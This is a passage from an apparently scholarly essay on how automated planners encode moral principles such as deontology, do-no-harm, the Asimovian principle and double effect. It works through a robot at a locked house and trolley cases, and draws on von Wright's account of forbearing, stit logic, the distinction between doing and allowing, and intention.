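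*Bounded Morality* (2026) represents deontology in much the same way, within a more general model of moral computation. Any option that breaks a rule receives a value of minus infinity, which makes it inadmissible. This shortens the search, but it can also leave no options, especially when the model covers more people or a longer period. If a robot then stays outside the locked house, whether it has done something wrong depends on how the program represents refraining.

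*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a robot for which *steal* is a forbidden action. Before it answers an ambiguous command, the robot simulates each possible meaning and rejects those that would require a forbidden action or lead to a forbidden state. In the experiment, 80 people each watched one of two videos in which an office worker, alone in the building, asks the robot to steal the cash box so that he can give himself a bonus. There are two cash boxes, so the command is ambiguous. In one video the robot asks which box he means, as earlier systems would have done. In the other it replies that it can steal neither, because "steal" is a forbidden action.

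Viewers found the refusal more appropriate than the question. They were also less inclined to think the robot would be right to obey. The data were about 19 times as probable if the refusal lowered these ratings as they were if it made no difference. Jackson and Williams wanted to stop robots from sounding willing to do wrong, and for that purpose the result is good. But it depends on the worker's choice of words. If he had asked the robot to *get* the cash box, which takes the same movements, the ban on stealing would not have applied.

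The designers could also forbid the state in which the robot has the cash box. Jackson and Williams do this for a fragile vase in a demonstration. But the robot could then no longer fetch the box for the bookkeeper in charge of it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that avoiding forbidden actions and states is not enough for robots that must work in many different settings, and say they are developing robots that can learn which norms apply in which context.

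### What people supply themselves

If the modeller assumes that an operator is bad, people who hear only the program's conclusion may have to guess that assumption. The user study by Krarup and colleagues shows that people readily do so. The researchers recruited 300 people online and excluded anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty, leaving 245 for the analysis. Each participant read the lever version of the trolley problem and then a robot's judgement of it.

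In the six conditions, the robot's judgement followed deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle, and was either short, covering only pulling the lever, or longer, also comparing this with doing nothing. The short deontological judgement was that the man may pull the lever because "pulling a lever is not inherently bad". The reason in the short utilitarian judgement was that five saved lives are better than one.

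Participants then read the footbridge case and predicted the robot's view of it, setting aside their own. They rated on a five-point scale how likely the robot was to conclude that pushing the man was ethical, that refraining was ethical, that both were, or that neither was. Those who had read a deontological judgement thought the robot was much less likely to approve of pushing than the utilitarian groups did, in both the short and the long versions (p < 0.0001 for each). They also thought it was more likely to approve of refraining.

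The utilitarian groups could make this prediction by counting the lives in the new case. The deontological groups lacked the information they needed. Even if pulling a lever is not inherently bad, pushing a man off a bridge might be, since u(pull) = 0 is compatible with any value of u(push). Krarup and colleagues suggest that participants inferred for themselves that pushing someone is inherently bad, and count this as a success because the explanations were meant to help people understand the robot's reasoning and the predictions were correct for the model by Lindner and colleagues.

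It is less clear how much the deontological explanation contributed, because all six groups read some explanation and there is no way to tell what people would have predicted without one. Many of them may already have thought that pushing was wrong and expected the robot to treat it as wrong. Whether or not the explanation helped, the participants supplied the number for pushing themselves, and they predicted correctly because they happened to agree with the modellers. Reasonable modellers may disagree about the numbers for the locked house, so someone told only that treating a patient is not inherently bad could not predict whether the robot would go in.

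### Is this the modeller's job?

Lindner and colleagues could reply that none of this is a fault in their test. If an engineer enters the wrong weight for a beam, a correct program will give a wrong answer until the weight is corrected. Likewise, the modeller has to represent the situation faithfully, and the test only has to give the correct answer for that representation.

This reply has some force, because a planner may produce thousands of plans, many of them long. A modeller who has carefully considered thirty operators once does not have to read all the plans, since the program will find a bad operator even at the nine-hundredth step. But while an engineer can weigh a beam, nobody can settle by inspecting the house whether getting in is one operator or two, or whether either of them is bad in itself. Both encodings describe the door, the frame and the patient correctly, so both meet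 the standard of fit that Ghallab and colleagues propose. To choose between them on moral grounds, the modeller would first have to decide whether the robot may go in, which is what the program was meant to determine.

Some recent systems give the modeller more help. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) note in *Principles2Plan* that writing ethical rules by hand is laborious and that the rules depend heavily on context. For example, an unauthorised shortcut may be justified if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but not on a leisure trip. In their prototype, the user supplies a planning domain, a problem and some general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. A language model drafts specific rules and gives reasons for each. The user corrects the rules and rates the importance of their ethical features, such as dishonesty, from 1 to 5. The system then turns the rules into action costs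 for an ordinary planner and shows the resulting plan beside the one the planner would produce without the rules.

This makes the assumptions much easier to see and argue about. It also lets the rules depend on circumstances, which would help with the jammed door. However, the user still has to provide the domain first, so the choice between break-in and the two smaller operators comes before any rules. Zhong and colleagues say their system may need a lot of human intervention. In an earlier evaluation of the method, the language model successfully generated code 82.2% of the time.

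Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, attach the moral mark to a transition, which is more specific than an operator because it consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. In their main example, Hal has lost his insulin and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have her permission to enter her house and take it. One of the moral theories in the model forbids any chance of breaking the law, and the modellers specify that taking the insulin breaks the law while waiting does not. If we marked transitions in the example of the locked house, forcing the door could be bad without consent and neutral with it, so the robot would help the woman with the jammed door.

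The modellers still have to decide which transitions to mark as bad. In the simplest version of the insulin case, going to Carla's house and taking the insulin is a single action. The version that Kolker and colleagues use in their experiments has separate steps for going there, searching, leaving money and taking the insulin. They also test two theories of stealing, one that forbids it absolutely and one that allows it with compensation. In their planner, a bad mark does not always rule out an action. When the absolute ban had the same rank as concern for Hal and concern for Carla, the planner still produced a plan to steal the insulin.

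### The invariance test

If two encodings represent the same situation and differ only in how they name or divide up the same conduct, a moral principle should give the same verdict on corresponding plans. We can apply this *invariance test* even when we cannot tell which encoding is best. With the numbers above, the deontological principle fails the test because it permits ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ but forbids ⟨break-in, treat⟩.

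Planning researchers have a precise notion of equivalence that covers part of this. *D-VAL* (Shrinah, Long and Eder, 2021) defines the reach set of a planning domain as all pairs of states where some sequence of operators leads from the first to the second. Two domains are functionally equivalent if they have the same reach set, apart from the names of their predicates. A *macro operator* is a single operator that replaces a sequence. To build one from two steps, we take the preconditions of the first step, add those of the second that the first does not bring about, and combine the effects. Combining force-door and enter this way gives exactly break-in. The precondition door=open disappears because force-door makes it true.

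Adding break-in to the original domain therefore does not change the reach set. Replacing the two smaller operators with break-in is a slightly bigger change, because a robot that has only break-in cannot enter a house whose door is already open. This makes no difference to the task here, since both versions lead from the same initial state to the same goal state.

However, functional equivalence is not enough for two plans to deserve the same moral verdict. If lying to Frank and begging him had the same preconditions and effects, a domain with only one of these operators would be functionally equivalent to a domain with both. Yet no deontologist would conclude that a plan with the lie deserves the same verdict as a plan without it. The invariance test therefore requires the two plans to stand for the same conduct. Lying and begging are different conduct, whereas break-in is a single name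 for forcing the door and entering.

A simple way to make the deontological principle pass is to give each merged operator the lowest of its parts' numbers. The merged operator is then bad exactly when at least one of its parts is bad, so merging never changes a verdict. Adding the numbers would not work, because a lie valued at −1 and a kindness valued at +1 would merge into a neutral operator. But under the lowest-number rule, break-in gets the value 0, since both its parts have the value 0. A modeller who thinks that breaking in is wrong would have to say that forcing doors is wrong, and so condemn the woman with the jammed door, or that entering is wrong, and so condemn almost everyone.

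As long as the numbers are assigned to operators, we cannot consistently hold these three claims: neither forcing a door nor entering is bad in itself, breaking in is bad in itself, and dividing the same conduct differently should not change the verdict. The first two are hard to give up because most people believe them. Giving up the third would mean that a robot's permission to enter could depend on how many operators its programmer used.

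The problem also arises without any disagreement between modellers. Researchers often add macro operators automatically, because they can speed up the search for a plan. Suppose a modeller has given force-door the value −1 and a tool later adds break-in. If the program treats operators without a number as neutral, ⟨break-in, treat⟩ passes the test even though it includes the forbidden step. The rule of the lowest number would prevent this. A tool like D-VAL, which already searches a domain for macro operators, could also flag macros whose numbers do not match those of their parts, but it could not identify which number to change.

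Programs can partly avoid the difficulty by judging the states a plan passes through instead of its operators. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023) expresses values as formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. A formula such as "the robot is never inside while consent=no" rules out both plans for the locked house but allows the robot to force the jammed door. However, a formula that forbids a door being open while the robot is outside would rule out only the three-step plan, because the merged operator skips that state. The consent formula also gives the same result whether the occupant has refused to let the robot in or has never had the chance to answer. To do better, a program would have to work out whether the steps, in the circumstances, amount to a break-in.

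## Doing, refraining and doing nothing

When the planner finds no permissible way into the locked house, the robot stays outside, and its plan contains only the empty action ε. The plan would be the same if the robot's battery had died. Before blaming the robot for the patient going untreated, most people would want to know whether it could have helped and whether it knew someone needed help. They might also disagree about whether leaving a person to suffer is as bad as hurting them.

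### What refraining requires

Georg Henrik von Wright gave an influential account of refraining in the chapter *Act and Ability* of *Norm and Action* (1963). He calls it *forbearing* and distinguishes it from simply not doing something. An agent forbears to do something on a given occasion if and only if the agent can do it but does not. If a window is already closed, the people in the room do not close it, but they do not forbear to close it either. They also do not forbear to change the weather, because they cannot change it.

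Von Wright describes this as the weakest in a series of notions of forbearing. It does not require the agent to be aware of the opportunity. In the second sense, agents forbear only what they know they can do. In the third, they must also decide not to do it. In the fourth and strongest, they must also feel some temptation to do it, and we might then say that they abstain. A passer-by who could help the patient but never looks through the window forbears to help only in the weakest sense. One who looks in, thinks about helping and decides to walk on forbears in the third sense.

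He also classifies acts and forbearances by what would happen if the agent did not intervene. The last column of the table adds examples from the locked house.

| Without the agent | Act | Forbearance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists but will end | Preserving it | Letting it end | The patient is breathing but will soon stop |
| Something exists and will continue | Destroying it | Letting it continue | The door frame is intact |
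| Something is absent and will stay absent | Producing it | Leaving it absent | Nobody has treated the patient |
| Something is absent but will come about | Suppressing it | Letting it happen | A pan on the stove will soon catch fire |

If a robot could intervene in all four cases and does not, it refrains in four different ways, but a planner represents each of them by ε. The differences between the cases are in the rest of the planning task. The frame stays intact because facts persist unless an operator changes them, while the pan catches fire because of an exogenous event.

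Von Wright insists that forbearances have results and consequences just as acts do. If someone lets a pan catch fire, the damage to the kitchen is a consequence of that forbearance, and von Wright sees no difference in principle between it and a consequence of an act. He notes that this matters for a certain type of ethical theory. It also matters for planning, because ε has no effects.

Von Wright counts someone as able to do a thing if they know how to do it and usually succeed when they try. A robot that usually manages to force doors is therefore able to force this one even if it fails today. He accepts the odd result that an agent who tries and fails to do something within its ability has forborne to do it, though he says we could equally call this "failing to do". A man on the bank of a river too wide for him to swim cannot forbear to swim across, because he is unable to do it. He can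 forbear to try, but an observer would see him standing on the bank whether or not he was forbearing.

### Seeing to it that one does not

Nuel Belnap and other logicians have studied refraining in a logic built around the phrase "sees to it that", abbreviated *stit*. Belnap's *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (1991) represents time as a tree in which each moment has one past but may have several possible futures. A complete path through the tree is a *history*. An agent's choice rules out some histories but usually leaves several open, because other people and chance also affect what happens.

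Belnap's paper mainly uses a version of stit that refers to an earlier choice. *The deliberative stit* (Horty and Belnap 1995) defines a simpler version. An agent α sees to it that Q at a moment in a history if Q holds in every history compatible with the choice α makes there, and Q fails in some other history through the same moment. The second condition rules out whatever would have been true anyway. If it will rain whether or not a student works, the student does not see to it that it rains.

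To refrain is then to see to it that one does not see to it that Q:

[α stit: ¬[α stit: Q]]

The inner brackets mean that the agent sees to it that Q, ¬ negates this, and the outer brackets mean that the agent's own choice guarantees the negation.

Suppose the robot outside the house can either go in or stay outside, and let Q be "the patient receives treatment". If the robot goes in, the patient receives treatment. If it stays outside, a neighbour may or may not arrive with a key and treat her. There are three histories: the robot goes in, the robot stays outside and the neighbour comes, and the robot stays outside and nobody comes. In the first, the robot sees to it that Q, because going in guarantees treatment and in another history she is not treated. In the other two it does not, because if it stays outside, the neighbour might not come.

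The robot's choice to stay outside therefore guarantees that it does not see to it that Q, and it could have chosen otherwise. So it refrains from seeing to the patient's treatment in both histories, even the one where the neighbour treats her. But it does not see to it that she goes untreated, because it does nothing to keep the neighbour away. If the door is too strong for the robot, neither of its choices guarantees treatment, so it does not refrain from anything by staying outside. An agent with only one choice cannot refrain either, and Belnap remarks that we are in this situation when we are asleep.

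*Refraining* could also mean that the agent does not see to it that Q but could have, which is close to von Wright's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing* sets out both analyses, and the course notes *Seeing to it that*, from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, state as a theorem that they are equivalent for the deliberative stit. Whether an agent sees to something depends only on the agent's choice. So if the agent could have seen to it that Q but chose otherwise, that choice guarantees that the agent does not see to it that Q.

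Von Wright and Belnap disagree about what happens when someone refrains. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) points out that von Wright allows for a "zero action", in which the agent stays passive and nature takes its course, whereas for Belnap and his colleagues an agent who refrains must actively do something else. The empty action in planning looks more like von Wright's zero action.

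Stit logic and von Wright's account also differ about ability. In stit logic, an agent can see to something only if one of the agent's choices guarantees it. If the robot's treatment works 95 times out of 100, none of the robot's choices guarantees that the patient recovers. A robot that stays outside therefore refrains from giving her the treatment, but not from seeing to her recovery. On von Wright's account it forbears from both, because it would normally succeed. Von Wright's standard seems better for assigning responsibility, since hardly any rescue is certain to work.

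The formula also implies that a robot standing outside the house refrains from ringing the bell, painting the door and doing everything else that it could guarantee but does not do. Karpov (2022), in *How Many Ways are there Not to Act?*, blames this paradox on using one formula for everything that von Wright meant by not acting. He separates cases by what the agent's choice guarantees. Someone who might go to the beach can make sure of going, make sure of not going, or leave it to friends who may or may not invite them, which guarantees neither. This distinction is useful, but it does not explain why nobody would mention that the robot isn't painting the door. We usually speak of refraining when there was some reason to expect the act.

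Obligation supplies one such reason. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) formalises ten versions of the principle that agents can only be obliged to do what they can do. One of them, ought implies refrainability, says that an agent who ought to bring something about must also be able to refrain from it. By itself this does not exclude impossible duties, such as a duty to cause an eclipse of the moon, which anyone could easily violate. Van Berkel and Lyon's basic stit operator does not require that the result might not have occurred, so an agent counts as seeing to it that it causes no eclipse. They therefore also consider stronger principles, which combine the possibility of violating a duty with the ability to fulfil it.

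### Doing and allowing

Even if the robot refrained from helping the patient, that may not be as bad as injuring the patient. The British philosopher Philippa Foot defended this kind of distinction in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984). In one of her cases, rescuers can save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning in another, and Foot thinks they may leave the one to save the five. In a second case, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, and she thinks they may not do so. Saving the five means that one person dies in both cases, but in the second the rescuers start the sequence of events that kills that person, whereas in the first they only allow an existing sequence to continue. Foot held that our right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than our right to be helped.

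Warren Quinn, in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (1989), argued that someone can do harm without moving. In his example, a train on automatic control is on its way to save five people. The person in charge sees someone trapped on the track ahead but does not brake, because stopping would end the rescue. For Quinn this is close to running the trapped person over, since the person in charge lets the train continue because they want it to. In the planning formalism that Lindner and colleagues use, the train's movement would be an exogenous event, and not braking would be ε whether the person in charge chose not to brake or had fallen asleep at the controls.

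Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), explains why the distinction should matter. Our bodies and possessions would not really belong to us if other people could damage them whenever this did more good than harm, or if we always had to put them at other people's disposal. The ban on doing harm rules out the first, and the permission to allow some harm rules out the second. This justification supports the ban on breaking the patient's door better than it supports letting the robot stay outside, because a household robot has no life of its own to protect from endless demands for help, although its owner may have a claim on its time.

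James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones sets out to do the same, but the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push him back under if necessary. Rachels concludes that Jones is no better than Smith. Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but he objects to this way of arguing in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), because a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases but matter in others, as it might if Jones had stood to lose his own life by helping.

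In *The Act Itself* (1995), Jonathan Bennett tried to define the distinction between making something happen and allowing it to happen. Roughly, an agent allows something to happen if most of the ways it could have moved would have led to that outcome, and makes it happen if most would not have. Nearly every way the robot could move leaves the patient untreated, so the robot merely allows this. Bennett thought that such a difference in proportion could not matter morally.

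To apply Bennett's test, a planner would have to count operators instead of movements, so the result would depend on the encoding. At the start, the robot at the locked house can apply two operators, *force-door* and *ε*, and one of them leaves the door shut. If the modeller adds *ring-bell* and *look-around*, three of the four leave it shut. The robot's failure to force the door then becomes a clear case of allowing, although nothing at the house has changed.

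### How people judge harmful omissions

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether ordinary people draw this distinction. They gave visitors to a website pairs of short moral dilemmas that differed in only one feature. In some pairs, a person caused harm by acting in one version and by failing to act in the other. Other pairs varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, or whether there was physical contact with the victim. Participants rated the conduct on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory, and those who judged the two versions of a pair differently then had to explain why.

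People judged harmful acts to be worse than equally harmful omissions, and they could usually explain why. In about four fifths of their explanations for these pairs, they mentioned a difference that could justify the two judgements, compared with about three fifths for pairs that differed in physical contact and a third for pairs that differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. So people knowingly apply the distinction between acts and omissions.

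Later studies support the effect but also show its limits. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated a classic experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in which a tennis player either recommends a food that will make his rival ill or says nothing when the rival orders it. Their 313 participants also judged the recommendation more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. In a meta-analysis of 21 samples, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77). Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) did not find the difference among rural Maya in Mexico, although these participants did distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argued that earlier experiments had compared acts and omissions that broke different rules, and the effect disappeared when they made the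 rules equivalent.

A program meant to agree with most people could therefore reasonably judge omissions more leniently than actions. But half a standard deviation is a difference of degree. The people in these studies still thought the silent tennis player had done something wrong, whereas some programs can never classify doing nothing as wrong.

### Two ways to encode the lever

In the 2019 encoding by Lindner and colleagues, the bystander in the trolley problem can pull the lever or do nothing (ε). The lever initially points right, towards the five people. If the bystander does nothing, two exogenous events follow, and the bystander's plan contributes no effects to the outcome. The first event moves the trolley onto the right-hand track, and the second makes the five die.

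To apply the do-no-harm principle, the program replaces steps of the plan with ε and checks whether a harm disappears. If it replaces *pull*, the man on the side track survives, so the principle forbids pulling. If the plan contains only ε, the replacement changes nothing, the five die in both versions, and the principle permits the plan. A plan of doing nothing passes the test in any task, however many people die, because the test compares plans with doing nothing. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018) states the assumption that doing nothing is neutral and therefore always permitted.

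The 2022 encoding by Krarup and colleagues has no exogenous events. It has three true-or-false variables, *5willdie*, *1willdie* and *done*, of which only 5willdie is true at the start. The goal is done, and there are two operators without preconditions (the sign ⊤ means "true"):

- pull = ⟨⊤, ¬5willdie and 1willdie and done⟩
- refrain = ⟨⊤, done⟩

Refraining is now an operator that the bystander must choose to reach the goal, as Belnap would want, but its only effect is to record that the bystander has made a decision. Krarup and colleagues define a plan as causing a fact if the fact holds at the end and some operator in the plan has it as an effect. Their do-no-harm principle forbids a plan that causes a bad fact. Pulling causes 1willdie, so the principle forbids it. After refraining, 5willdie is true, but no operator in the plan has that effect, so the principle permits refraining. The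 system's explanation to the user is that "the death of the five persons is not caused by his action".

(The paper prints the definition of a bad fact the wrong way round, as 0 < u(p), which would make survival bad and death acceptable. The surrounding text has it correctly as u(p) < 0.)

Now suppose that a modeller believes that someone who knowingly leaves five people to die shares responsibility for their deaths, and writes this instead:

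- refrain = ⟨⊤, 5willdie and done⟩

The operator doesn't change the course of events, because 5willdie was already true and the operator only makes it true again. The initial state, the final state and the moral valuation stay the same. But the plan now contains an operator with 5willdie as an effect, so by Krarup and colleagues' definition it causes the five deaths, and do-no-harm forbids refraining. Do-no-harm still forbids pulling too, so the bystander has no permissible option. Krarup and colleagues' method for generating permissible plans would report that the task has no solution.

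The 2019 test would give a different result for the same modified operator. Replacing refrain with ε leaves 5willdie true at the end, because it was true at the start, so the plan passes. Krarup and colleagues look for the harm among the listed effects, while Lindner and colleagues compare what happens with and without the step. The second method is harder to influence by rewriting an operator, but a modeller cannot use it to count an omission as a cause.

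The original operator reflects a view about omissions, just as the modified one does. It treats refraining as having no effects, whereas von Wright holds that letting something happen does have results. A modeller who leaves 5willdie out of the effects has decided in advance that do-no-harm will excuse the bystander. The modified operator does have a fault, however. If the bystander first pulled the lever and then refrained, it would put the five back in danger, and all six people would die. This gives some support to the objection that it is a bad model because effects should be changes and refraining changes nothing, but the modeller could prevent the problem by allowing refrain only while done is false.

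Participants in Krarup and colleagues' user study may not have found this excuse obvious. Some read only that pulling is impermissible because it causes a death, while others also read that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths. When both groups predicted the robot's judgement of the footbridge case, the second group rated refraining as more likely to be permissible, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Krarup and colleagues suggest that people who read only about pulling found it harder to infer that the robot would accept inaction.

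### The Asimovian principle at the locked house

Lindner and colleagues' Asimovian principle does hold agents responsible for what they fail to prevent. It permits a plan π with final state sₙ if and only if, for every fact *f* that holds in sₙ and has u(*f*) < 0, there is no alternative plan π′ whose final state lacks *f*. The only harms that may remain at the end are therefore those that the agent could not have avoided by any plan. Every plan this principle permits is also permissible under do-no-harm, because if no plan avoids a harm, leaving out steps of the present plan does not avoid it either.

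In the locked house, two facts have negative values: u(untreated) = −5 and u(damaged) = −1. The verdicts follow in three steps.

1. The plan ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ ends with a damaged frame. The plan ⟨ε⟩ ends with an intact one. The robot could have avoided the damage, so the principle forbids going in.
2. The plan ⟨ε⟩ ends with an untreated patient. The plan ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩ ends with a treated one. The robot could have avoided this harm too, so the principle forbids waiting.
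3. Any other sequence either includes force-door or does not. If it does, the frame is damaged at the end. If it does not, the robot never gets in and the patient is untreated. Each sequence therefore ends with at least one harm that another would have avoided, and the principle forbids them all.

The first step uses ⟨ε⟩ as an alternative, although it does not reach the goal of treating the patient. Lindner and colleagues evidently allow such alternatives. Their procedure for checking the principle replaces the original goal with the goal of avoiding the harm. They also conclude that neither trolley problem has a permissible plan, which requires comparing plans that save the five with doing nothing. If only plans that reach the goal counted as alternatives, the robot would be permitted to go in, because all of those plans damage the frame.

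Merging force-door and enter into break-in does not change the result, because the principle depends only on final states. In this respect it does better than the deontological test. But it does not depend on how bad the harms are. A value of −0.001 for a scratch on the door would forbid the rescue just as −1 does. Asimov's own first law concerns only harm to human beings, so it would not forbid damaging the door frame. The modeller could imitate this by setting u(damaged) = 0, which would permit the rescue and forbid waiting. But all the principles use the same valuation, so the damage would not count in the utilitarian test either, even when comparing two otherwise equally good ways of getting in.

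The dilemma can also disappear if the modeller adds an exogenous event, such as paramedics with a key arriving at time point 10 and treating the patient. Waiting then leads to a treated patient and an intact door, so the principle permits waiting and forbids forcing the door. It permits waiting even if the patient is in pain until the paramedics arrive, unless the modeller adds a fact that records the pain.

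The Asimovian principle forbids forbearing to prevent a harm, even in von Wright's weakest sense. A robot violates it by failing to prevent a harm that some sequence of operators would have prevented, even if the robot did not know of any such sequence. Checking whether one exists can be as hard as planning itself. This is a severe standard for blame, but it could still be reasonable for a designer who wants to know what a better planner would have achieved.

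### What the empty action leaves out

Besides representing a choice to do nothing, ε pads plans that end early and replaces steps that the program leaves out. Benninger's program also uses it to replace a step that has become impossible. A robot that chooses to stand still, one that has finished its work and one that cannot carry out its next step may therefore all have the same entry in their plans.

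The table gives five reasons why the robot might still be outside the house.

| Situation | Could it help? | Does it know? | Has it decided not to? | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is too weak to force the door | No | Yes | No | ε |
| It has not noticed the patient | Yes | No | No | ε |
| It has noticed her but neglects to do anything | Yes | Yes | No | ε |
| It is waiting for paramedics | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now | ε |
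| It declines to enter because she has forbidden it | Yes | Yes | Yes | ε |

A program could recover the first difference from the planning task, because the weak robot's task would have no applicable force-door operator. That difference is all that von Wright's weakest notion of forbearing and the stit formula require. Neither the task nor the formula represents what the robot knows, so they do not distinguish the robot that has not noticed the patient from the others.

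Waiting and declining are hard to tell apart even with von Wright's stronger notions, because in both cases the robot knows it could go in and decides not to. They differ in the robot's reasons and in what it would do if the situation changed. If the paramedics cancelled, a robot waiting for them would force the door, while a robot respecting the patient's refusal would stay outside. A fixed sequence such as ⟨ε, ε, ε⟩ contains no instruction for that case.

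If a modeller adds the operators *wait*, *neglect* and *decline* with no preconditions or effects, the planner can swap one for another without changing the outcome of a plan. This is true even if only *neglect* has a negative number. If the planner deletes bad operators before it starts, as Krarup and colleagues propose for deontology, it can use *wait* instead of *neglect*, and a robot that ignores the patient would still have a plan.

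Encoding what the robot knows works a little better. The modeller could add a variable *noticed*, an operator *look* that makes it true, and a rule that the robot can force the door only after noticing the patient. The final state would then show whether the robot knew about her. But if the robot never looked, its plan would again contain only ε, whether it had no reason to look or was trying not to find out.

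## Intending, means and side effects

A plan doesn't record why an agent acts or waits. If two robots force identical doors, one to treat a patient and the other to steal her necklace, an observer can't tell which is which until both are inside. Ethics also distinguishes what people aim at from what they merely expect to result. The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, depends on this distinction, so a program that applies the principle to plans needs a substitute for intention.

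### Acting for a reason

Anscombe uses the question "why?" to pick out what someone does for a reason. In one variation of the pump case, the man knows about the poison but doesn't care, since he only wants his wages. Anscombe concludes that he intentionally fills the cistern but does not intentionally fill it with poisoned water. She admits that this makes it hard to find any intentional act of poisoning. Most people would still blame him for the deaths.

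Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention involves more than the attitude and belief that make up a reason in Davidson's account, because it also commits the agent to a plan. The plan is usually partial, and the agent fills it in later. An intention to get into a locked house, unlike a mere wish to be inside, requires the agent to work out how, give up options that would get in the way, and try again if the first attempt fails.

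Bratman tests his account on two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber means to kill the children in a school in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber means to destroy a munitions factory and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths. Suppose each is also considering a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to give up the troop movement, since it would ruin his plan, while Strategic Bomber can go ahead with it. Strategic Bomber foresees the deaths without intending them, and this affects how he plans even if the two raids look alike.

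### Entering with intent

English law makes intent part of the definition of burglary. Under section 9 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits burglary by entering a building as a trespasser with intent to steal something in it, inflict grievous bodily harm on someone there, or do unlawful damage. Someone who climbs through a window to steal a necklace is a burglar on entry, even if the jewellery box is empty, whereas someone who climbs in to get out of the snow is only a trespasser. If the second person then notices the necklace and takes it, that is also burglary, because the section covers trespassers who steal, or try to, once they are inside.

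Knowledge matters as well. In *R v Collins* (1972), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who climbed in through a bedroom window and said he thought the woman inside had invited him. The judges held that, in burglary, people enter as trespassers only if they know they are trespassing or are reckless about it.

None of this appears in an operator. To model the thieving robot, we can add a variable *necklace* (in place, taken) and an operator *take*. Its plan is ⟨force-door, enter, take⟩, while the other robot's is ⟨force-door, enter, treat⟩. The first two steps have the same preconditions and effects in both plans, so if both robots stop in the hall, they reach the same state. Yet a person in the thieving robot's place would already have completed the offence.

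The operators do not represent knowledge or belief either, so the task cannot describe an agent who is mistaken about an address. The planner also treats every effect as certain, so in a sense any harm in the final state counts as foreseen, but only if the modeller included it.

### The goal and the means test

Lindner and colleagues represent the agent's aim with the goal condition s⋆, which differs between the thief and the rescuer. To find out what the agent uses to reach the goal, they apply a *means test*, in which they delete an effect from the plan and check whether the plan still succeeds.

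Let π be a plan that ends in state sₙ, and let *g* be a goal fact that holds in sₙ. A fact *m* is a means to *g* if and only if deleting the effect *m* from some subset of the operators in π makes the plan end in a state where *g* no longer holds. When the program runs the modified plan, it follows the rule for counterfactual questions and skips any operator that has become inapplicable.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits π if and only if no fact that holds in sₙ and has a negative value is a means to a goal fact. The principle of double effect permits π if and only if it meets five conditions:

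1. Every operator in π has a value of at least 0.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
4. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits π.
5. The values of the facts in sₙ add up to more than 0.

The second and third clauses stand in for the agent's intentions. If the rescuing robot's goal also included frame=damaged, because its designer disliked the patient, the same plan would fail the third clause. If the robot's goal were only to be inside the house, which has a value of 0, the plan would fail the second clause.

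In the bridge case, the variable *man* has the values onBridge and deadOnTrack, and *men*, for the five people on the track, has the values alive and dead. The operator and the event are:

- push = ⟨man=onBridge, man:=deadOnTrack⟩
- advance = an exogenous event at time point 1, with the effect men:=dead if man=onBridge

The goal is men=alive. The five are worth 5 alive and −5 dead, the man is worth 1 on the bridge and −1 dead on the track, and push itself is worth −1. After ⟨push⟩, the man lies dead on the track, so the event's condition is false and the five survive. If man:=deadOnTrack is deleted from push, the man stays on the bridge, the trolley kills the five, and the plan misses its goal. The man's death is therefore a means, and the plan fails the fourth clause. It also fails the first, because push is bad in itself. It meets the other three, with a final value of 5 − 1 = 4.

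The definition mentions subsets because the same effect can occur more than once. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object in a dark room. Deleting the lighting effect from only one of these steps leaves the room lit, so the program also has to try deleting it from both. But always deleting every occurrence would be wrong. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but removing one does. The program therefore has to consider every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional occurrence.

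A plan that do-no-harm permits can still fail the means test, as a counterexample from Lindner and colleagues shows. An operator makes two facts true, *p* and a harmful fact *h*. An exogenous event then brings about the goal if *p* and *h* are both true or both false, and it makes *h* true in any case. Do-no-harm permits the plan because leaving out the operator would not prevent the harm. But if we delete only *h* from the operator's effects, *p* is true and *h* is false when the event occurs, and the plan misses its goal. The harm is therefore a means, even though the agent could not have avoided it.

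### A damaged frame or a broken door

In the house example, forcing the door has two effects, door:=open and frame:=damaged. The damage is the only harm that the plan causes in the final state. If we delete it, the door still opens, the robot still enters, and the patient still receives treatment. The damage is therefore a side effect, and the plan passes the means test. The plan also meets the other clauses because its operators are neutral, its goal is good, and its final state is worth 4.

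Another modeller might not think the frame deserves a variable of its own, and might give *door* the values locked and broken instead:

- force-door = ⟨door=locked, door:=broken⟩
- enter = ⟨at=outside and door=broken, at:=inside⟩

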